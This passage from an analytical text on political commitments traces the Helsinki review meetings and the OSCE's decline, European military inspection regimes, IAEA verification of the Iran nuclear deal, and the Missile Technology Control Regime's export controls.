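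These groups needed a government to present their findings at the review meetings. Members of the US Congress visited Moscow within a month of the signing, and dissidents and Jewish activists there pressed them to act. In June 1976 Congress set up the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission, to monitor how the signatories carried out the Act. Kissinger opposed it as an intrusion on the executive's control of foreign policy, and President Gerald Ford signed the bill in private without a statement.

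The commission's *Implementation of the Final Act* (1977) called the first two years "more productive than the Commission expected" but far short of the Act's promises. It held the Warsaw Pact countries mainly responsible for the failures on human rights, but noted that the Act's commitments were much more demanding for them than for the West, since an open society can ease travel without endangering its political system. Even so, it found that France, Britain and the United States had not fully adjusted their own visa practices.

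The Act gave people a reason to collect evidence about their governments but did not protect them from those governments. Soviet police arrested Orlov and four other prominent activists in early 1977. Orlov received a seven-year sentence, and in September 1980 the authorities put him in solitary confinement for six months for protesting about camp conditions and interference with his letters. They imprisoned or exiled most of the Ukrainian group and confined some activists in psychiatric hospitals. In Czechoslovakia, the police arrested three Charter 77 spokesmen, including the playwright Václav Havel, and many signatories lost their jobs. Soviet authorities made more than 150 arrests of human rights activists in the six months before the Madrid meeting.

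The people who took these risks still wanted the meetings to go ahead. In August 1980, when Americans were debating whether to boycott the Madrid review meeting as they had the Moscow Olympics, the Moscow Helsinki Group advised them to attend.

### Belgrade, 1977–78

The first review meeting seems to have had some effect before it began. Soviet Jewish emigration rose from about 1,150 a month in 1976 to about 1,800 a month shortly before the meeting. Czechoslovakia offered an amnesty to people who had left after 1968, and resolved 13 of 20 outstanding cases in which children were separated from relatives in the United States. These steps were small, and the Helsinki Commission considered most such gestures cosmetic, but their timing suggests that governments wanted to improve their records before others examined them.

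The meeting went badly. President Jimmy Carter had made human rights central to his foreign policy, and he sent Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, to lead the American delegation. Goldberg named individual prisoners and the governments that held them. The Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, called this interference and at one point threatened to break up the meeting. Several West European and neutral delegations also resented Goldberg's approach, because they were getting relatives and ethnic minorities out of the East more quietly and feared he would endanger the whole process.

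Delegations submitted more than 90 proposals in Belgrade and adopted none. The Soviet Union rejected any mention of human rights in the concluding document, so the text recorded little more than that participants had exchanged views, disagreed, and would meet in Madrid in November 1980. The head of the Swiss delegation judged the meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

Soviet delegates had also responded with speeches criticizing American unemployment and racial discrimination, which weakened their own argument that a state's treatment of its citizens was no other state's concern. The criticism may have had some effect on the United States. Eastern delegates attacked it for not having ratified the two UN covenants on human rights, and Fry counts Carter's submission of the covenants to the Senate among the administration's attempts to improve its own observance.

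### Madrid, 1980–83

By the second meeting, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and Moscow was trying to cut the time for reviewing the record. Nine weeks of preparatory talks failed to produce an agenda. Delegates stopped the conference clock to gain time, and Spain opened the meeting fifteen minutes before midnight on the last possible day, still without an agenda. In the compromise that followed, Western governments accepted a shorter review and gave up the automatic requirement to schedule another meeting.

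The six-week review was nevertheless more thorough than the one at Belgrade. The United States cited 60 individual cases from the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, and this time many allies and neutral states also made specific complaints. Soviet delegates did not answer some criticism that would have provoked furious replies three years earlier.

At Madrid, governments also used linkage, making progress on one subject depend on progress on another. Moscow wanted a conference on military security and disarmament in Europe, while Western governments wanted stronger promises on human rights. Both subjects belonged in one concluding document, which needed everyone's consent, so neither side could get the part it valued while rejecting the rest. NATO had already refused at Belgrade to set up a working group on military security without equivalent progress on human rights.

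The bargaining took almost three years. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, Western ministers came to Madrid to denounce it, and their delegates then sat in silence through the drafting sessions. In March 1982 the participants suspended the meeting for eight months. When they returned, they still argued at length over small differences in wording. One draft sentence encouraged "genuine and positive efforts" to carry out the Act. Western delegates wanted to remove the adjectives, because Soviet officials could say that the efforts of the imprisoned monitors were neither genuine nor positive.

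In the summer of 1983 both sides accepted a Spanish compromise. The Soviet Union got its security conference, to open at Stockholm in January 1984. Western governments got new language on monitors, religious freedom and trade unions, and a meeting of experts on human contacts that Moscow had firmly opposed. Malta then blocked the document because it wanted a special meeting on Mediterranean security. It gave way when it learned that the others would go ahead without it, which suggests that a consensus rule is less absolute when a small state stands alone.

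### Vienna, 1986–89

The third meeting opened in November 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for twenty months. According to Valls, this was the first time the Eastern governments did not answer complaints by invoking non-intervention, and the discussion of human rights became fairly constructive. The long concluding document of January 1989 greatly expanded the list of rights and freedoms. It also set up a series of conferences on the "human dimension" in Paris, Copenhagen and Moscow. Governments agreed on new security talks at the same time, so linkage still shaped the text.

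Linkage was weak between the Madrid and Vienna meetings because the subjects were negotiated separately, which let Moscow agree to one and refuse the others. The Stockholm conference produced an agreement on military security in 1986, but expert meetings on human rights and related subjects in Ottawa, Budapest and Bern produced none, according to the Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2024). Western governments could do little until Vienna brought the subjects together again, when they used the imbalance to argue for more progress on rights.

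Linkage also did more to secure promises than to make governments keep them. In early 1982 NATO governments demanded that Poland release its prisoners, lift martial law and resume dialogue with the Church and the trade union Solidarity before negotiations could go on. Poland had not met these conditions by November, but the negotiations resumed anyway. States kept some parts of the Act better than others. Reviews at Belgrade and Madrid found that governments had met their obligations to give notice of military exercises, and giving notice was far easier for them than tolerating dissent.

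### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights norms in the Final Act contributed to the fall of communism. On this view, the Act gave dissidents a standard their own rulers had signed and gave Western governments a reason to take up their cause, so regimes that wanted trade and good relations with the West had more to lose from repression.

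Orlov's group and Charter 77 used the Act to challenge their governments' conduct, and Western delegations repeated their evidence to those governments at review meetings. In Poland, a committee that had begun by defending workers organised the country's first Helsinki monitoring group in 1979 and helped to found Solidarity in 1980. Václav Havel of Charter 77, who had been imprisoned, became president of Czechoslovakia in December 1989. Repression had broken up many of the groups by then, but people still had the idea that citizens could hold the state to a text it had signed.

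The opposing view is that little moved until Gorbachev. Bond (2025), in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*, describes the review meetings of the first decade as unproductive and says that the communist bloc began to take its promises on human rights seriously only after 1985. Figures on Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, which Fry reproduces from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, allow a rough test:

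| Year | Emigrants | Stage of the Helsinki process |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,733 | Negotiations begin |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Leaders sign the Final Act |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Belgrade meeting opens |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Between meetings |
| 1980 | 21,471 | Madrid meeting opens |
| 1983 | 1,314 | Madrid meeting ends |
| 1986 | 914 | Vienna meeting opens |
| 1987 | 8,155 | Vienna meeting in session |

Soviet emigration fell by 94 per cent between 1980 and 1983, while Western delegates at the Madrid review meeting were complaining about it most persistently. If review meetings had made Moscow observe the Act, emigration should have risen or at least held steady during them. It had also been higher in 1973, before the Act existed, than in any other year up to 1987 except 1979. Emigration appears to have followed the general state of relations between Moscow and the West, which collapsed after the invasion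 of Afghanistan. It is only one of the Act's subjects, but governments raised specific cases and could count the results.

The table doesn't show that Gorbachev alone caused the rise in emigration either. He took office in March 1985, but emigration stayed at around a thousand a year until 1987, when it rose almost ninefold while the Vienna meeting was in session. The timing could mean that, as a reformer, he needed something from the West and learned through the review what it wanted in return. It could also mean that he had simply consolidated his power by then.

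By the late 1980s the Soviet Union, Hungary and Poland were opening up, while East Germany, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria remained rigid. All of these communist states faced the same reviews, so the reviews cannot explain the difference. It probably came from their leaders' outlook.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, and Bond holds a version of both. He credits the Act with a key role in ending the Cold War. The Helsinki Commission goes further and calls the role "pivotal", though it owes its existence to the Act. There is good evidence that the Act changed what dissidents and Western governments did, and that the meetings kept attention on its promises through ten years of poor observance. When a Soviet government became willing to change, it had an agreed text to work toward and an organised opposition that knew the text well. The hardest part of Thomas's claim to establish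 is that the Act helped make that government willing, and nothing in the record of the meetings before 1985 establishes it.

### From meetings to a permanent organisation

Until 1990, the Helsinki process continued only because participants at each meeting agreed to hold another. That year, leaders at a summit in Paris began to give it permanent institutions, and in 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE now has 57 participating states, a secretariat and a Permanent Council in Vienna, an office in Warsaw that observes elections, and missions in a dozen countries. The Soviet government had wanted a permanent body in 1975, but one of the main tasks of the body it eventually got was to examine how governments treated their citizens.

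In October 1991 the participants seemed to settle the old quarrel over Principle VI. Meeting in Moscow, they "categorically and irrevocably" declared that commitments on human rights were a legitimate concern of all of them. Vladimir Putin went back on this in a 2007 speech, when he attacked the OSCE as an instrument of other countries' foreign policy and called its human rights work interference. After invading Georgia in 2008, Russia forced the OSCE's mission there to close, and in 2014 it kept monitors out of Crimea. Bond concludes that Putin has violated all ten Helsinki principles.

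He also thinks Western governments are partly to blame for the OSCE's decline. They used it to examine post-communist countries but kept it away from their own problems, such as Northern Ireland. The European Union shielded its members and candidates from most OSCE scrutiny except election monitoring. At the Belgrade and Madrid meetings, by contrast, each side had been able to examine the other, although the process was unpleasant.

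Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 forced the OSCE to evacuate its monitoring mission there. Authorities in the occupied areas imprisoned some of the mission's local staff, so monitors were again in prison for work that Russia had once agreed to. In December 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister was still calling for the release of three of them, according to *Рада міністрів ОБСЄ у Лугано* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

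The consensus rule damages an organisation more than it damaged a series of meetings. The Helsinki process of the 1970s had no common budget to approve every year and no standing chair to replace, so a hostile government could block little between meetings. The OSCE needs unanimous agreement to approve its budget and to choose its chair. From 2021 it had no approved budget and ran on monthly emergency allotments, which made long-term planning very difficult. Kantaria (2026), in *Consensus or Collapse?*, notes that the states finally agreed on a budget in March 2026 but kept the consensus rule that had caused the trouble. She recommends more flexible procedures but advises against suspending any state, because that would cost the OSCE its value as a place to talk.

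The OSCE agreed on its 2027 budget much faster, in late November 2026. Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, said his country had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its objections. He added that spending on the OSCE's human rights institutions, which Moscow distrusts, would stay at the 2026 level (Mamrov, *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, 2026). The veto therefore lets a government under review help decide how much its reviewers can spend.

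The OSCE states have not agreed on a chair to succeed Switzerland, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. Their annual ministerial meeting, held in Lugano on 3 and 4 December, did not settle the question, and the American and Russian foreign ministers stayed away, according to Noovo Info's *L'OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). Six countries had offered to take over, as Corriere del Ticino reported in *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026). Some Western governments questioned the human rights record of one candidate, Azerbaijan, which objected to their interference, according to Xinhua's *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解* (2026).

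The Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, warned the meeting that without a chair there would be "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue" (Ziegler, 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*). If he is right, one unfilled post could end a dialogue that continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the invasion of Ukraine.

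Governments still invoke the Act. At an event alongside the Lugano meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, accused several Western countries of never having taken their Helsinki commitments seriously, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026). Bond, writing for the Act's fiftieth anniversary, considered the OSCE's near-term prospects poor but argued against closing it. He pointed out that the Act gave hostile blocs a way to regulate their relations, and he expected Russia and the West to need something very similar again after the war in Ukraine.

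## Verification, from troop inspections to the Iran nuclear deal

The Helsinki review meetings depended on evidence gathered by private citizens, who often lost their freedom for it. The same governments gradually agreed to let one another gather evidence about military exercises. From 1987, a state in Europe could send inspectors onto a rival's territory 36 hours after asking, under a text that was only politically binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, also a political commitment, gave international inspectors daily access to the country's main enrichment plant. Intrusive verification therefore does not require a treaty, but it is less clear how much it helps a commitment last.

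### From advance notice to inspection

An army about to attack looks much like an army on exercise, because in both cases troops leave their barracks with tanks, fuel and ammunition. The confidence-building measures in the Helsinki Final Act were meant to make the two easier to tell apart. The main one was a promise to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. States could choose whether to invite observers, and no state had a right to inspect. In the Soviet Union, the promise covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

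The Stockholm conference of 1984–86, which Moscow had wanted and obtained at Madrid, produced much stricter rules. A week after it opened, NATO's members proposed 45 days' notice, compulsory invitations to observers and on-site inspection. Delegates spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about whether to adopt concrete measures at all, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations. Agreement came within reach only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated it would accept inspections.

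The Stockholm Document also barred very large exercises at short notice. A state that wanted to exercise more than 75,000 troops in January 1989 had to tell the others by 15 November 1987. For an exercise of more than 40,000 troops, a state had to list it in the calendar it circulated by 15 November of the year before.

The first Vienna Document followed in 1990. Its text, reproduced by the European history archive CVCE, added new measures to the Stockholm ones. States began exchanging data on their forces every year and could visit one another's units to check the figures. They have revised the document several times, most recently in 2011.

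| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required for | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops | Compulsory invitation from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
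| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | Three, and only one from any one state | Three, plus up to 15 visits to check data on its units |
| Soviet or Russian territory covered | 250 km from European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Everything west of the Urals |

### One inspection, from request to report

Suppose that in 1988 Norway suspected the Soviet Union of holding an unannounced exercise near Leningrad. Under the Stockholm rules, Norway would send Moscow a request, with copies to every other participant, giving its reasons, the coordinates of the area it wanted to inspect, and how its team would travel. Moscow would have to reply within 24 hours and could refuse only if it had already accepted three inspections, or one from Norway, that year. It could dispute Norway's reasons, but the dispute could not delay the inspection.

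Within 36 hours of the request, up to four Norwegian inspectors could enter the country, with diplomatic immunity and their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Soviet officers would accompany them. The inspectors could split into two groups, work from the ground or the air, and return to any part of the area as often as they liked for 48 hours. Norway would then write a report and send it to every participant. The whole process would take about three and a half days, plus the journey from the border to the area.

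The United States carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Moscow could keep the inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, but it could not close off a whole training area to hide an exercise. Observers had less freedom than inspectors, because the host planned their programme, drove them around and briefed them each day.

Inspection on these terms cuts the detection delay in the formula, the time a breach can stay hidden, from years to days. The unverified initiatives of 1991 had nothing comparable. But three inspections a year could not cover a country the size of the Soviet Union, and each covered an area no larger than one army would need for an exercise. A state had to suspect a breach at a particular place before it could use its right to inspect. For this reason, the document also gives a role to "national technical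 means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other intelligence equipment.

States could also avoid the rules more easily than the thresholds suggest. They did not have to give advance notice of an exercise if their own troops had no warning of it, and they had to invite observers to such an exercise only if it lasted more than 72 hours. The thresholds applied to a single exercise under a single command. Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, reports that NATO complained Russia exploited this by dividing large exercises into smaller ones, some regular and some called at short notice, each with fewer than 13,000 troops. Russia complained about NATO exercises near its borders and about defects in the document.

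### The procedure for unusual military activity

The Vienna Document has a separate procedure for troop movements that alarm another state. The alarmed state can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the alarmed state can call a consultation, which other participants may attend. It can then call a meeting of all participants, where the OSCE's Permanent Council sits jointly with its Forum for Security Co-operation, the body that deals with military matters. The meeting can recommend measures but cannot impose them.

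Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russian troops were gathering near its border and in Crimea. Russia reportedly stayed away from the joint meeting, but in May it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, and it pulled some of its forces back. Only OSCE states can read the Swiss report, so it could do little to reassure or alarm anyone else.

Russia sent thousands of troops back to the border that November. In January 2022 it declined Latvia's request for an inspection in the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, reportedly because of Covid-19. On 9 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus to explain a large exercise it was about to hold with Russia.

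Belarus did take part in the procedure, attending a meeting on 14 February, though it insisted in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) that its presence did not mean it accepted the use of the procedure against it. It maintained that the exercise was below the reporting threshold. On the day of the meeting, it also agreed with Ukraine that each would observe the other's exercises. Lithuania's delegate welcomed this willingness to talk, in a statement published by the OSCE (2022), and contrasted it with Russia's conduct. But Belarus's cooperation was not a reliable sign of safety. Ten days after the meeting, Russian forces, including some that had been waiting in Belarus, attacked Ukraine from the north, east and south.

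Ukraine sent its own request to Russia on 11 February. According to Davis, the 48 hours allowed for a reply passed without one. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* quotes Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, as saying that Moscow replied on 14 February, which would have been a day late. In that reply, Russia denied conducting any significant activity that required notice, and on that ground it refused to attend either of the meetings that followed.

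Forty-four states came to the first meeting, on 15 February. At the second, on 18 February, Ukraine said Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops and more than 1,800 tanks near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea (OSCE, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council*, 2022). Even the lower troop figure was fourteen times the threshold for giving notice of an exercise. Ukraine asked Russia to disclose the size, equipment and location of the extra units and how long they would stay. Its delegate predicted that Russia would ignore any recommendations. Canada pointed out that Russia regularly used its right to inspect other countries while obstructing inspections on its own territory.

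The meeting lasted a little over two hours. The invasion began six days later.

### What remains of the European measures

The Vienna Document still exists, but what participants do now differs greatly from what it calls for. They are supposed to reissue it every five years and have not done so since 2011. They agreed on four smaller changes, but Russia would not agree to broader modernisation unless NATO changed its behaviour, and NATO governments accused Russia of not observing the existing text. Davis notes with some surprise that in 2022, after the invasion, both Russia and Ukraine still reported their arms imports and exports for the previous year. In 2023, however, Russia stopped taking part in the annual exchange of data on its forces, so its neighbours lost the declared figures that verification visits were meant to check.

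The binding treaties that accompanied the Vienna Document also eroded, which suggests that its lack of legal force was not to blame for its own erosion. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990 set limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft, and Russia suspended its participation in 2007. The Open Skies Treaty entitled states to fly over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. Davis calls the Vienna Document the "last pillar standing" by February 2022. It may have lasted longer partly because it required less of states, which had to be open about what they were doing with their weapons but did not have to limit them.

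### The limits on Iran

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, called for much more. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other states and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the text, which describes its measures as voluntary, and the State Department told Congress that the deal consisted of political commitments.

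The deal's main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before the deal and removed roughly two thirds of them. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

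| Subject | Limit | Duration | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years | Up to 60 per cent |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg in the form of gas, or about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years | Nearly 10 tonnes of uranium |
| Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years | Many more, including newer types |
| The underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years | Enriching to 60 per cent |

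American officials said the limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the deal raised it from two or three months to about a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked Iran's compliance with the deal. It already inspected Iran's declared nuclear material under a binding safeguards agreement required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal added 25 years of monitoring for uranium, starting at the mines, and 20 years for the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran could not easily have diverted uranium or centrifuge parts from the monitored sites, so a secret bomb programme would have needed its own supply of ore and its own centrifuge factory.

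Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit places a state has not declared. If Iran objected to a visit, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the agency. If they could not agree, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit that the others wanted. Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clear out a small workshop. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That is probably true, but work on a bomb's other components may leave none of these traces.

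### What the inspectors found

The limits took effect in January 2016. Over the next two years, the agency's quarterly reports repeatedly showed Iran within them, except on heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium. Iran had agreed to keep no more than 130 tonnes and slightly exceeded that twice in 2016. Inspectors reported the excess, Iran sent it abroad, and the deal continued. Without the inspectors' measurements, the other governments could have argued for months about whether a slight excess was the start of a larger breach.

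The agency had less success with Iran's past. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until 2003, and its board closed the inquiry. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Inspectors later found uranium particles, apparently left over from the old programme, at places Iran had never declared. Like the Stockholm inspectors, they were effective once they had a reason to look at a particular site.

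Compliance with the deal was good until it broke down, and the evidence that it changed behaviour is the strongest for any commitment discussed so far. Iran had been expanding its capacity before the deal, cut it sharply under the deal, and rebuilt it after the deal failed. Unlike the two nuclear powers in 1991, it evidently gave up equipment and material that it still wanted.

### The American exit and the Iranian response

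President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that they did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. The inspectors' findings had no bearing on these objections. The day after his announcement, the head of the agency confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump could leave without a vote in Congress or advance notice.

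Iran kept to the main limits for another year while the European governments looked for ways to preserve its trade. It then stopped complying in announced steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any operational limits. In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 per cent, in February it ended the extra monitoring the deal had added, and in April it began enriching to 60 per cent.

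Iran said that it would reverse these steps if sanctions relief returned, and for the first two years it let the inspectors document each one. As reciprocity theory predicts, Iran ended its restraint in stages after it lost the sanctions relief it had received in exchange. Iran announced what it was doing, so the inspectors had nothing to uncover.

The deal did contain a penalty. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant notified the Security Council of serious non-performance, unless the council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them suspended, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return on their own. The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, but most council members said it had lost that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions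 returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called the move void.

By then there was little left for the penalty to enforce. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

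The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The agency had estimated that this included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which by the agency's own standard would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

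A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further attacks on nuclear sites. The agency has since lowered its immediate request to "incremental steps" toward inspection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents access. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, answers that they are blaming the victim for an interruption the attackers caused, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He has a point about how the interruption began, but that doesn't explain why inspectors still cannot enter when the agency says they are ready.

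The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). He was referring to the safeguards agreement, which is binding and outlasted the deal but has not opened the sites to inspectors either.

### Cheating and leaving

Inspections deter cheating by shortening the time it can stay secret. They can also calm false alarms, as the heavy-water episode suggests. The evidence is limited, however, because a crisis that inspectors prevent leaves little trace.

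Verification helps others discover a breach sooner, but it reduces a government's desire to commit one only by removing the hope of secrecy. A government that leaves an agreement openly has already accepted that others will know. When the United States restored its sanctions, Iran had less to gain from restraint, and more cameras at Natanz could not have changed that. In February 2022, Russia was massing its troops in plain sight and was willing to let 44 governments draw their own conclusions from its absence.

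Defenders of verification can reply that this sets the standard too high, because inspectors who cannot make a government keep its promise may still give its rivals time to prepare. Davis takes roughly this position on the Vienna Document, judging that such measures provide early warning at best, and that in 2022 they drew critical attention to the Russian build-up but did not reverse it.

It is doubtful that the document added much warning, since satellite images had already revealed the troops, and Canada cited such images at the meeting of 18 February. The document did provide a set of questions that a government with peaceful intentions could easily have answered, and a public record that Russia did not answer them. But Russia's failure to answer was an ambiguous signal, because it had also skipped the meeting in April 2021 and did not invade that spring. Its response to inspections may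 have been a better guide. Russia admitted Swiss inspectors in May 2021 and turned away Latvian inspectors about a month before it attacked, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

The argument that inspections provide warning time is stronger for Iran, but that time depends on the limits as much as on the inspectors. With a breakout time of a year, other governments would have had most of that year to respond if inspectors noticed a violation within a few weeks. By early 2025 Iran had so much uranium enriched to 60 per cent that American officials put breakout at a week or two. The agency was still measuring the stock accurately, but governments would have had very little time to act on a warning. Since June 2025 the agency has been without the measurements as well as the limits.

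Inspections can give governments time to respond, but inspectors cannot decide how governments use it. After 2019 the other participants had several years of reliable information about Iran's advances. During that time they held negotiations that failed and imposed sanctions, and the United States eventually resorted to bombing. This kind of warning also depends on states normally cooperating. A refused inspection is alarming when a state usually accepts them, but Russia stopped supplying its data in 2023, so its neighbours would learn much less from another refusal.

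## Shared control lists and the Missile Technology Control Regime

Missiles spread partly because companies sell engines, guidance equipment and special materials to foreign buyers. A government that promises to stop this has to control its firms as well as its officials. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a political commitment among exporting countries to apply the same controls. Seven states announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Each member writes a shared list of controlled items into its national law, which makes the controls legally binding on companies even though the commitment does not legally bind states.

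### How the regime works

The regime's main threshold dates from June 1983, when a US Defense Department working group wanted to define a nuclear-capable missile. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms, so the group chose a payload of 500 kilograms. It based the range of 300 kilometres on the Korean peninsula, the most compact theatre to which it expected such missiles to spread. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reproduces this account.

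The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set out how a government should decide on an export. A technical annex lists the equipment, software and technology they apply to, in two categories:

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Complete systems | Rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km | Other rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km |
| Other items | Major subsystems, such as rocket stages, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, and the factories that make Category I items | Components, propellants, materials and test equipment, many with civilian uses |
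| Rule | Strong presumption of denial, with exports only on "rare occasions", and no exports of factories | Case-by-case review |

Category I includes space launchers because their technology is nearly identical to that of ballistic missiles. It also includes cruise missiles and large drones, but the guidelines exclude crewed aircraft. Before exporting a Category I item, a government must obtain a binding undertaking from the recipient government about its use. The exporting government also takes responsibility for ensuring the item is used only for the stated purpose. The same presumption of denial applies to a missile of any size if a government believes it is meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each government still decides whether to export, in its "sole and sovereign judgement".

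Members change the annex and admit new members by consensus. Italy blocked India's application in October 2015, and India joined in June 2016 after the two countries reached a deal, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. Members are supposed to hold a plenary meeting every year, but they held none in 2010, 2018 or 2020. The regime has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry acts as its point of contact and circulates its working papers, and members meet in Paris every month, according to the MTCR's website.

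Members also tell one another when they refuse an export. Suppose Germany stops a company from exporting a guidance component, and the buyer then approaches a French supplier. If France approved the sale without knowing about the refusal, the German company would have lost business and the buyer would still have the component. Under the regime's "no-undercut" policy, France has to consult Germany before considering the sale, according to the MTCR. Karako describes a stricter rule, under which members deny any item that another member has denied. Either version makes it harder for one supplier to profit from another's restraint, but the policy does not apply to suppliers outside the regime.

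### From the annex to a licence

The annex goes out of date as engineers develop new materials and designs, so experts from the member governments revise it regularly. They agreed on eight changes in Busan, South Korea, in October 2016 (Murphy, 2016). One added composites made from ultra-high-temperature ceramics, which can protect the parts of a missile that get hottest in flight.

The United States applies the annex through two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's *Product Guidance* explains that the department incorporates the annex into its regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. By 2001, its control list included about 120 entries for missile-related reasons. The Arms Export Control Act requires the Secretary of State to list every annex item that the dual-use rules do not cover, so the two departments together must cover the whole annex.

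Suppose an American manufacturer of these ceramics receives an order from a foreign aerospace company. Items controlled for missile reasons need a licence for every destination except Canada, so the manufacturer applies to the Commerce Department. Officials examine whether the export would contribute materially to the spread of missiles, and the department denies the licence if they conclude it would. The guidelines list factors for them to consider, including the missile and space programmes of the buyer's country and the risk of terrorists obtaining the ceramics.

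If the ceramics could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's government must first promise that the buyer will use them only as stated and will not pass them on without American consent. If the department refuses the licence, the United States can tell the other members, who should then consult it before selling the buyer the same material.

A product not on the list may still need a licence. Under a catch-all control, a company must ask permission to export an unlisted item if its government has warned that the item may be for such a delivery system. A company that already knows this must tell the government.

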